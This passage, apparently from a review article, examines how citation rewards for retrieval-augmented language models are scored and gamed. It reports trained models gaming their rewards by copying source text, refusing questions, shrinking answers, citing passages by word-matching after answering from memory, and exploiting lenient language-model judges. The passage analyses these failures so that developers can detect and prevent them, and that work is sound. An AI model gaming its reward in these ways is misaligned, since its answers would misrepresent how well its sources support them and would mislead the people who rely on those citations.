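| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
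| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| Direct preference optimization | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers shrank to a fifth of their original length and lost many of the expected facts. The KL penalty prevented extra copying, but the model refused more questions and wrote more empty sentences. The penalty for copying made it refuse most questions. Direct preference optimization toward the better-supported answer in each pair also increased copying. When the two answers in each pair contained nearly equal amounts of copied text, copying still rose, but less, to 44.9 percent.

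The KL result helps reconcile this study with the one by Roit and colleagues, who always used a KL penalty. In both studies, the model copied only slightly more than before but wrote less, and some of what it wrote was less specific.

Across all the models and question sets that Pham and colleagues tested, the median result of each training method was a lower error rate in the sentences that the models wrote themselves. But two language models that compared whole answers didn't rate any method's answers above those of the original models.

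GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforced copied sentences in high-reward answers regardless of what they contributed. This made the copying harder to prevent. Among the sentences whose probability changed, GRPO raised the probability of 72.0 percent of the copied ones, 75.5 percent of the supported ones that the model had written itself, and 58.8 percent of the empty ones.

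### What remained after training on citations

Huang and colleagues trained with a correctness reward as well as citation scores, and their model didn't collapse into very short answers. The correctness reward probably helped, because answers that left out expected facts earned less. However, their model, training method and penalty also differed from those of Pham and colleagues.

They did find that the answers moved closer to the wording of the passages. A correctness score based on key facts doesn't discourage this, because a copied sentence that contains an expected date passes both the correctness check and the citation check. They didn't measure how much the copying increased, so the increase could have been mild or severe.

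Their inspection of 30 answers gives some idea of which faults survived training. The percentages they report imply 19 citation errors:

- In 12, the model misread the cited text. Ten of these involved a single passage, and two involved a wrong connection between passages.
- In 6, the model cited passages that had nothing to do with the sentence.
- In 1, it stated a fact from one passage but cited another.

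Asked about the singer Michael Kiske's bands, the model misread a passage saying that he had released a solo album under the name "Kiske" and listed Kiske as a band. Another answer said that 34 Purdue football players had received all-star recognition and that "four of these" were in the Pro Football Hall of Fame. The passages gave both numbers but didn't say that the four were among the 34.

Errors like these could easily get past a checker. The sentence about the Hall of Fame cites only the passage with the figure of four, and the checker isn't given the earlier sentence that "these" refers to. If it interprets "these" as Purdue players in general, it will accept the sentence. But Huang and colleagues don't report whether the checker accepted the 19 errors, or what errors the model made before training. The results are consistent with training that removed the easily detected errors and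 left the subtler ones, but misreadings may have been just as common before training.

### Citations that the model didn't use

A citation can also be correct without having influenced the answer. Suppose a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a passage that states this and cites it. An entailment checker and a person who reads the passage should both accept the citation.

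*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation, and defines a citation as faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and causally influenced it. Whether the passage influenced the statement matters less to a reader who only wants to confirm the fact than to one who relies on the model to follow a medical guideline. If the guideline changes, the model may keep giving the old dose from memory, even though its earlier correct citations suggested that it was following the guideline.

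To look for such citations, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to cite sources, answer questions from five passages. They then added a few words from a cited statement to a different passage and ran the model again. If the model now cited the altered passage for that statement, they took this as a sign that it chose citations by matching words. When the new answer repeated the statement, the model cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time if the passage was random, 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent if the answer had already cited it for something else.

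These rates don't account for citations that the model would have given anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, with a control without the added words. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the cartoon instead.

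For relevant but uncited passages, the added words moved the citation in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and in 3 percent on a set with web passages. For passages that the answer already cited, counting any citation of the altered passage is misleading. That rate is 79 to 90 percent with the added words, but 100 percent in the control without them.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None did detectably better than the original model, and one was 3 points worse on the web passages. The test would probably have detected a change of about 7 points. None of the agents had been trained with a separate citation reward, so the result doesn't show what such a reward would do.

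An entailment-based reward may not teach a model to rely on its sources, because the checker gives the same result whether the model used a passage to write its answer or found the passage afterwards. A model that knows many answers could earn the full citation reward by getting better at finding matching passages. Its citations would then be correct more often, even if it still answered from memory.

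Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the test can be interpreted another way. Once they add the words to a passage, the passage does contain them, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explained the result. The test also measures how easily a citation moves, which is only indirect evidence of how the model reached its original answer.

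Developers can reward a model for depending on its sources, but they have to change the sources to measure that dependence. Khan and Bhuyan suggest running their test during training and penalising citations that follow the added words. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a reward based on whether the model becomes less confident that the cited evidence is helpful after that evidence is corrupted.

### How preference rewards fail

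Training on people's overall preferences can also teach a model bad habits, but usually different ones. Roit and colleagues compared their method with an earlier model trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. That model's summaries averaged 37.1 tokens, compared with 26.6 for the entailment-trained model and 27.7 for their model before reinforcement learning. The checker accepted 94.6 percent of the preference-trained model's summaries and 99.4 percent of the entailment-trained model's. The two projects started from different models, so the reward may not explain the whole difference in length.

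Votes in Search Arena suggest that a preference reward could encourage irrelevant citations. A support reward should discourage those, but it can encourage copying, vague sentences and omissions that readers would dislike.

A checker's mistakes are easier to identify because each verdict is a definite claim about whether a passage supports a sentence, and a person can read both to see whether it is right. If people read 200 accepted sentences and find that 10 percent lack support, the true rate is probably within about 4 points of that. They can also look for a pattern in the sentences the checker got wrong.

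A fall in overall preference is harder to detect and to explain. If readers preferred the original model's answers 55 percent of the time, a test would need about 780 comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Even then, researchers couldn't tell from the votes whether readers objected to the citations, the length or something else.

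Errors are also usually easier to correct with a checker. Developers can train it on examples of the mistakes they found and rescore old answers without collecting new votes. With a preference model, they may need new comparisons that separate good citations from other features that accompany them. In either case, they also have to retrain the language model, because replacing the reward doesn't remove behaviors the model has already learned.

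A better checker won't stop a model from copying or leaving out difficult details, since the verdicts on those sentences may be correct. Developers can detect these behaviors by tracking answer length, refusals, copied text and correctness alongside the citation scores. But discouraging one behavior can make another worse, as the penalty for copying showed. Preference votes may be more useful here, because people can notice that an answer has become vague or incomplete even when every sentence has support.

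## Other ways to score support and to guard against a faulty checker

Developers can score citations without the yes-or-no entailment check used in ALCE. A language model can judge support and give partial credit, an NLI model can distinguish contradictions from missing evidence, and a program can remove a source to test whether the model that wrote the answer relied on it. Each method fixes some of the ALCE check's errors but introduces others.

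### How DR Tulu scores citations

DR Tulu, the agent that writes long research reports, puts a tag around each claim that it supports with a source. The tag contains the identifiers of the cited snippets, extracts from web pages or papers the agent has retrieved. Shao and colleagues split each report into claims, and a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each claim.

If a claim has citations, the judge reads all the cited snippets together. It gives a support score r of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and a relevance score p of 1 or 0. If a claim has no citations, the judge decides whether it needs one. In that case r is 0 if the claim needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't, and p is always 1. The score for the claim is

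f = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if r and p are both 0,

and the citation reward for the whole report is

0.6 · (average f over all claims) + 0.4 · (share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved snippet).

The second part is 0 if the report cites nothing.

This removes two faults of ALCE's recall score. A partly supported claim scores 0.67 instead of 0, and a sentence such as "I'm happy to help" no longer lowers the score when it has no citation.

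The relevance score hardly affects the reward, however. If the judge finds no support, f is 0 regardless of relevance, and if it finds at least partial support, the snippets are almost certainly relevant. Since the judge reads the snippets together, a useless source cited beside a good one should normally pass both tests.

The next table applies the reward to the three-sentence answer about American independence. Its second sentence has a useless citation to a passage about Africa, and its third needs a citation but has none. The figures are calculated from the formulas, on the assumption that the judge and the entailment checker make no mistakes.

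| Edit | DR Tulu's citation reward | ALCE's citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting value) | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Drop the useless citation | 0 | +0.13 |
| Cite an irrelevant source for the third sentence | 0 | −0.10 |
| Cite a partly supporting source for the third sentence | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Cite a fully supporting source for the third sentence | +0.20 | +0.19 |
| Append three sentences that need no citation | +0.10 | −0.22 |
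| Replace every citation with an irrelevant source | −0.40 | −0.67 |
| Remove every citation | −0.80 | −0.67 |

DR Tulu's reward does not rise when a model removes a useless citation, and it cannot fall when the model cites a doubtful source for a claim that had no citation. Under Huang and colleagues' scheme, adding a doubtful citation raises the expected reward only if the source has more than a one-in-four chance of passing. A model could also raise DR Tulu's reward by adding sentences that need no source. A report whose citations are all irrelevant still gets 0.4 from DR Tulu's reward, because the identifiers are real.

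### When the reward was on

Shao and colleagues used the citation reward for the first 650 of 4,000 training steps, then switched it off because it had stopped improving the agent and the calls to the judge made training much slower. Each step used 256 reports, eight for each of 32 questions. The finished agent averaged about 36 citations per report on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. If each training report had 36 cited claims and each claim took two calls, one step would need about 18,000 calls for the cited claims alone.

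At step 3,350 they switched the reward back on because the citations had got worse, and they left it on until the end. Over all of reinforcement learning, citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 65.3 to 90.5 percent and recall from 51.6 to 71.6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged these citations, so the gains don't depend on errors peculiar to GPT-4.1-mini. But the rubrics were also changing the agent's behaviour during training and may account for some of the improvement.

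The only direct test of the reward ran from step 650 to step 1,300. Across four benchmarks, the version that kept the reward averaged 60.6 and the version that dropped it averaged 61.2. Both had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so the result shows only that continuing it had little effect on overall performance. Shao and colleagues don't give separate citation scores for the two versions. But citation precision and recall make up half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score, which was 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. A large loss of citation quality after step 650 is therefore unlikely.

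The decline seems to have come more slowly. *DEEPRUBRIC* reports DR Tulu's citation recall as 76.1 percent at step 1,000 and 73.7 percent at step 1,900, both with the reward off. Recall ended at 71.6 percent, even after the reward had been back on for 650 steps. Precision fell from 90.6 to 88.6 percent, then ended at 90.5. These differences are small and may partly reflect different evaluation runs, but they fit the observation that citations got worse without the reward.

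### Adding rules about format

*DEEPRUBRIC* trains another research agent with an adapted version of DR Tulu's reward. It keeps the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but replaces the simple check of identifiers with a broader format score:

format score = v · m · (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n).

Here v is the share of identifiers that match a retrieved snippet, and m is the share of cited claims that aren't trivially short. The score d measures how widely and evenly the citations are spread through the report, and n is the number of distinct sources divided by six, capped at 1. The citation reward makes up 0.2 of the total reward, and the rubrics 0.5.

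The length rule stops a model from getting the full format score by citing single words. The spacing rule is more questionable, since the claims that need sources may all be in one part of a report. Citing six sources instead of one adds only about 0.013 to the total reward if nothing else changes. But with GRPO, even this small a difference can decide which reports training favours when the other scores are nearly equal.

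During 140 steps of reinforcement learning, the agent's citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 83.9 to 91.5 percent and its citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2 percent. Almost all of the gain in recall came in the first 75 steps. *DEEPRUBRIC* doesn't include a run without the citation reward, so the gains can't be attributed to that reward.

Checking identifiers is the most reliable part of both rewards because a program can do it exactly. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a similar check for agents that write peer reviews and authors' replies. Their program compares each citation with the log of the agent's searches, so an invented paper should fail even if its title is plausible. The check takes little computation, but it can pass a real paper that is irrelevant to the claim.

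### What language-model judges get wrong

A language-model judge can recognize paraphrases and technical terms that a small NLI model might miss, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. The prompts in *DEEPRUBRIC* allow a partial-support grade when a small portion of the claim contradicts the snippet. Suppose an answer dates the Treaty of Paris to September 3, 1784, but the source gives September 3, 1783. The claim could score 0.67 for partial support despite the wrong year, or even get full marks, since the top grade requires support for only most of the claim.

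The description of full support also says that the claim and the snippet are "almost identical" in parts, which could lead the judge to give copied text higher scores. The prompt's check for uncited claims exempts summaries of claims that already have citations. A model can therefore draw a conclusion without finding a source that states it, but an unsupported conclusion may pass the check if it reads like a summary.

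Shao and colleagues used an even more lenient rule in a separate evaluation on genetic variants. When only a source's title was available, they instructed the judge to count the source as supporting a claim if the title suggested that the paper was likely to be relevant. Using this rule in a reward would encourage a model to cite papers with suitable titles, regardless of what the papers found.

Leniency isn't limited to these prompts, since GPT-4 accepted more unsupported claims than TRUE did in *AttributionBench*. Su and colleagues argue that different judge models and prompts often give inconsistent rewards, which makes training unstable. Repeating the same evaluation may cause less variation. When Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the same answers twice on three benchmarks, the averages changed by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. However, this test measured answer quality rather than citation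 support, and stable averages can hide changes in individual verdicts.

A cheaper judge may be good enough. Shao and colleagues also ran the training using Qwen3-8B, the small open model that DR Tulu started from, to both write the rubrics and judge the answers. After 1,000 steps, the agent scored 85.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, compared with 85.8 for the version trained with GPT models, and its average over four benchmarks was 1.3 points lower.

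### Penalising contradictions

TRUE gives a sentence 0 if the passage contradicts it and also if the passage doesn't mention the subject. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, separate the two cases. (The first author is not the Xu of CiteEval.) Their NLI model, RoBERTa-large-mnli, estimates the probabilities that a snippet entails a sentence, is neutral towards it or contradicts it. The score for one sentence and one snippet is

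1.0 · P(entailment) − 0.2 · P(neutral) − 2.0 · P(contradiction).

Each sentence receives its highest score over the available snippets, and the reward for an answer is the average over its sentences.

Xu and colleagues don't train the model on this reward, but use it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible steps while the model answers. At each step, the model can write an answer or retrieve more evidence. The program scores the resulting answers and makes more of its later attempts on the branches that scored well, with 24 attempts per question in total.

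A large penalty for contradictions discourages guessing. Suppose the only snippet gives the date of a treaty, and the model has a probability q of stating that date correctly. If the NLI model makes no mistakes, stating a date scores q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2 on average, while a sentence about something the snippet doesn't mention scores −0.2. Stating the date therefore has the higher average score only if q is above 0.6. If the penalty for a contradiction were 0.2 instead of 2.0, stating the date would have the higher average score for any q above 0.

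The same penalty makes false alarms harmful. If the NLI model wrongly labels one in three sentences of some kind as contradictions, those sentences score 0 on average even though the source supports them all. A model trained with this reward might learn to avoid writing such sentences.

Taking the highest score over the snippets also weakens the penalty. Suppose the answer dates the treaty to 1784, one snippet dates it to 1783, and another is about Africa. The first snippet gives a score near −2 and the second near −0.2, so the sentence receives the second score, the same as if no snippet had mentioned the date. Checking each sentence only against the source it cites would avoid this. Xu and colleagues report that a smaller penalty led to more hallucinated content, but their formula limits how often the penalty can apply.

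Scoring each snippet separately also gives too little credit to sentences that combine facts from several sources, which ALCE avoids by joining the passages.

Across six sets of questions, adding the guided search to a standard system raised citation precision from 52 to 82 percent and cut the rate of contradictions from 15 to 6 percent. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the same NLI model guided the search and graded the results. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference also rose, from 25.8 to 31.2 percent. That measure doesn't use the NLI model, so at least some of the answers did improve.

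The main drawback is speed, since every question requires repeated generation and checking. In the full system, which also selected its passages more carefully, raising the number of attempts from 24 to 64 and searching a deeper tree increased citation precision only from 85 to 87 percent. Xu and colleagues also warn that a general NLI model may miss subtle contradictions in law and medicine.

### Removing the source

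An entailment check can't show whether a model used the source it cites. Context ablation tests this by removing the source and measuring how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) used this idea as a reward in *SelfCite*. For a statement s, a context C and the cited text E, they add two quantities:

- necessity: log P(s given C) − log P(s given C without E)
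- sufficiency: log P(s given E alone) − log P(s given C)

The term log P(s given C) cancels, so the reward is log P(s given E alone) − log P(s given C without E). If the model gives the statement a probability of 0.4 with only the cited text and 0.05 with everything except that text, the reward is log(0.4 / 0.05), or about 2.08 with natural logarithms.

The probabilities come from the model itself, so the reward isn't affected by an NLI model's mistakes with numbers or technical terms. It can also reveal when the model has added a citation to a statement it was likely to generate without the passage. Removing the passage then hardly changes the statement's probability, so the reward is about zero, even if the passage fully supports the statement.

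A model can also depend on a passage that it has misread, as Huang and colleagues' model did when it listed "Kiske" as a band. Removing the passage would probably make the mistake less likely, so context ablation would reward the citation, while a good entailment checker would reject it. Developers could require a citation to pass both tests, but this would penalise correct citations for facts the model already knows.

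Repeated facts are also a problem. If two passages state the same date, removing one may hardly change the probability, so citing either alone earns little. Citing both earns more, even though the reader needs only one.

The method needs no human labels or separate judge, but the model has to process two altered contexts for each statement, which takes a lot of compute when the context is long. Chuang and colleagues used the reward to choose among candidate citations and to train the model. Citation F1 rose by up to 5.3 points on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents.

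### Testing with other checkers and planted errors

Whichever method supplies the reward, a different checker should evaluate the trained model, because the training reward can be misleading. When developing DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues trained one version directly from Qwen3-8B and another that had first learned from examples written by stronger systems. The version without examples earned the higher training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks, which used other judges and rubrics.

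They suggest that the agent may have learned to get high scores from GPT-4.1-mini in particular, but they didn't test this, and the different rubrics could also explain the gap. Within a single run, a higher training reward usually went with better benchmark results. A second checker is therefore most useful for comparing models trained in different ways, though it won't reveal errors that both checkers make.

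Developers can also plant errors to find out what a checker misses. *DEEPRUBRIC* replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible false ones, such as a wrong name or date. A judge then scored the original and altered versions of each report with two kinds of rubric. The original scored higher 93.9 percent of the time with rubrics derived from evidence collected before the question was written, and 86.8 percent of the time with rubrics derived from the question and a search.

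The same approach would work for citation checkers. Developers could change one figure in a supported sentence, which should turn the verdict from yes to no, or paraphrase the sentence, which should leave the verdict unchanged. These tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only the errors that developers thought to plant.

### Reading what the checker accepts

People who read accepted sentences can find unexpected errors, such as the small unsupported additions in the summaries of Roit and colleagues. Auditors should concentrate on high-reward answers from the latest version of the model, because training makes similar answers more likely. If 5 percent of the accepted sentences have a particular fault, auditors who read a random sample of 59 have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. For a fault in 1 percent of the sentences, they would need to read 299 to have the same chance.

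Developers should repeat the audit during training, since the model's faults change. Shao and colleagues, for example, restored the citation reward because they noticed that citations had deteriorated. Their experience doesn't show how much human readers would add to automatic scores, but a trial of regular human audits during citation training could measure this.

Auditors also need the exact text that the agent read. Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice within a short interval, and on average only 7.7 of the top ten results were the same. After a week, the average fell to 6.0. If auditors searched again instead of opening saved snippets, they could blame the agent for a change in the search results.

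### Combining checkers

A second checker can catch some of the first one's mistakes if the two err on different sentences. If two checkers each accepted 87 percent of supported sentences and 18 percent of unsupported ones, as TRUE did in ALCE's validation, and their errors were independent, requiring both to accept would let through only 3 percent of unsupported sentences but would also lower the share of supported sentences accepted to 76 percent.

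The error rates of TRUE and GPT-4 on the LFQA dataset in *AttributionBench* show how much the rule for combining verdicts matters. The last two rows again assume independent errors.

| Rule | Accepts unsupported claims | Rejects supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE alone | 2% | 36% |
| GPT-4 alone | 30% | 10% |
| Both must accept | under 1% | 42% |
| Either may accept | 31% | 4% |

Neither combination is clearly better than both checkers on their own. Real checkers also share errors, because they learn from similar data and tend to fail on the same sentences. Combining them would therefore probably help less than in the table. Using one model for two different scores gives even less protection. In DR Tulu's training, GPT-4.1-mini judged both the rubrics and the citations.

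Developers could instead have people review the claims on which the two checkers disagree. At the LFQA rates, that would be about 35 percent of claims if half of them were supported. People would still have to read a sample of the claims on which the checkers agree, to catch errors that both checkers make.

### Limiting citations and keeping preferences for the answer

The document-image model raised its recall just by citing more, which a limit on citations prevents. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses a softer limit, with no further bonus after six distinct sources but no penalty for extra ones. A fixed maximum for the whole report could be too strict for a long survey, so a limit for each claim may work better.

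Judging each source separately would penalize useless citations more directly. DR Tulu's relevance score p could be the share of a claim's sources that are relevant. In the independence answer, the sentence with one good and one useless source would then have a p of 0.5 and an f of 0.67, and removing the useless source would raise the citation reward by about 0.07. A claim with three sources would require four judge calls instead of two. This method still wouldn't detect whether two relevant sources repeat each other.

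Preference labels can still help catch vague or incomplete answers, provided that the judges compare the answers with the citations removed. The evidence for combining them with a separate reward for support is indirect. In Pham and colleagues' GRPO experiment, answers lost much of their content when only support was rewarded. DR Tulu's reward also covered content, and its rubric score on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 81.4 to 92.4 percent while its citations improved. But the two projects differed in many other ways, and DR Tulu used rubrics instead of preference labels.

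When the citations are removed, the choice of sources needs its own score. In their evaluation on genetic variants, Shao and colleagues scored evidence quality separately by checking whether the cited statements included the requested kind of evidence, such as laboratory tests on patients' cells.
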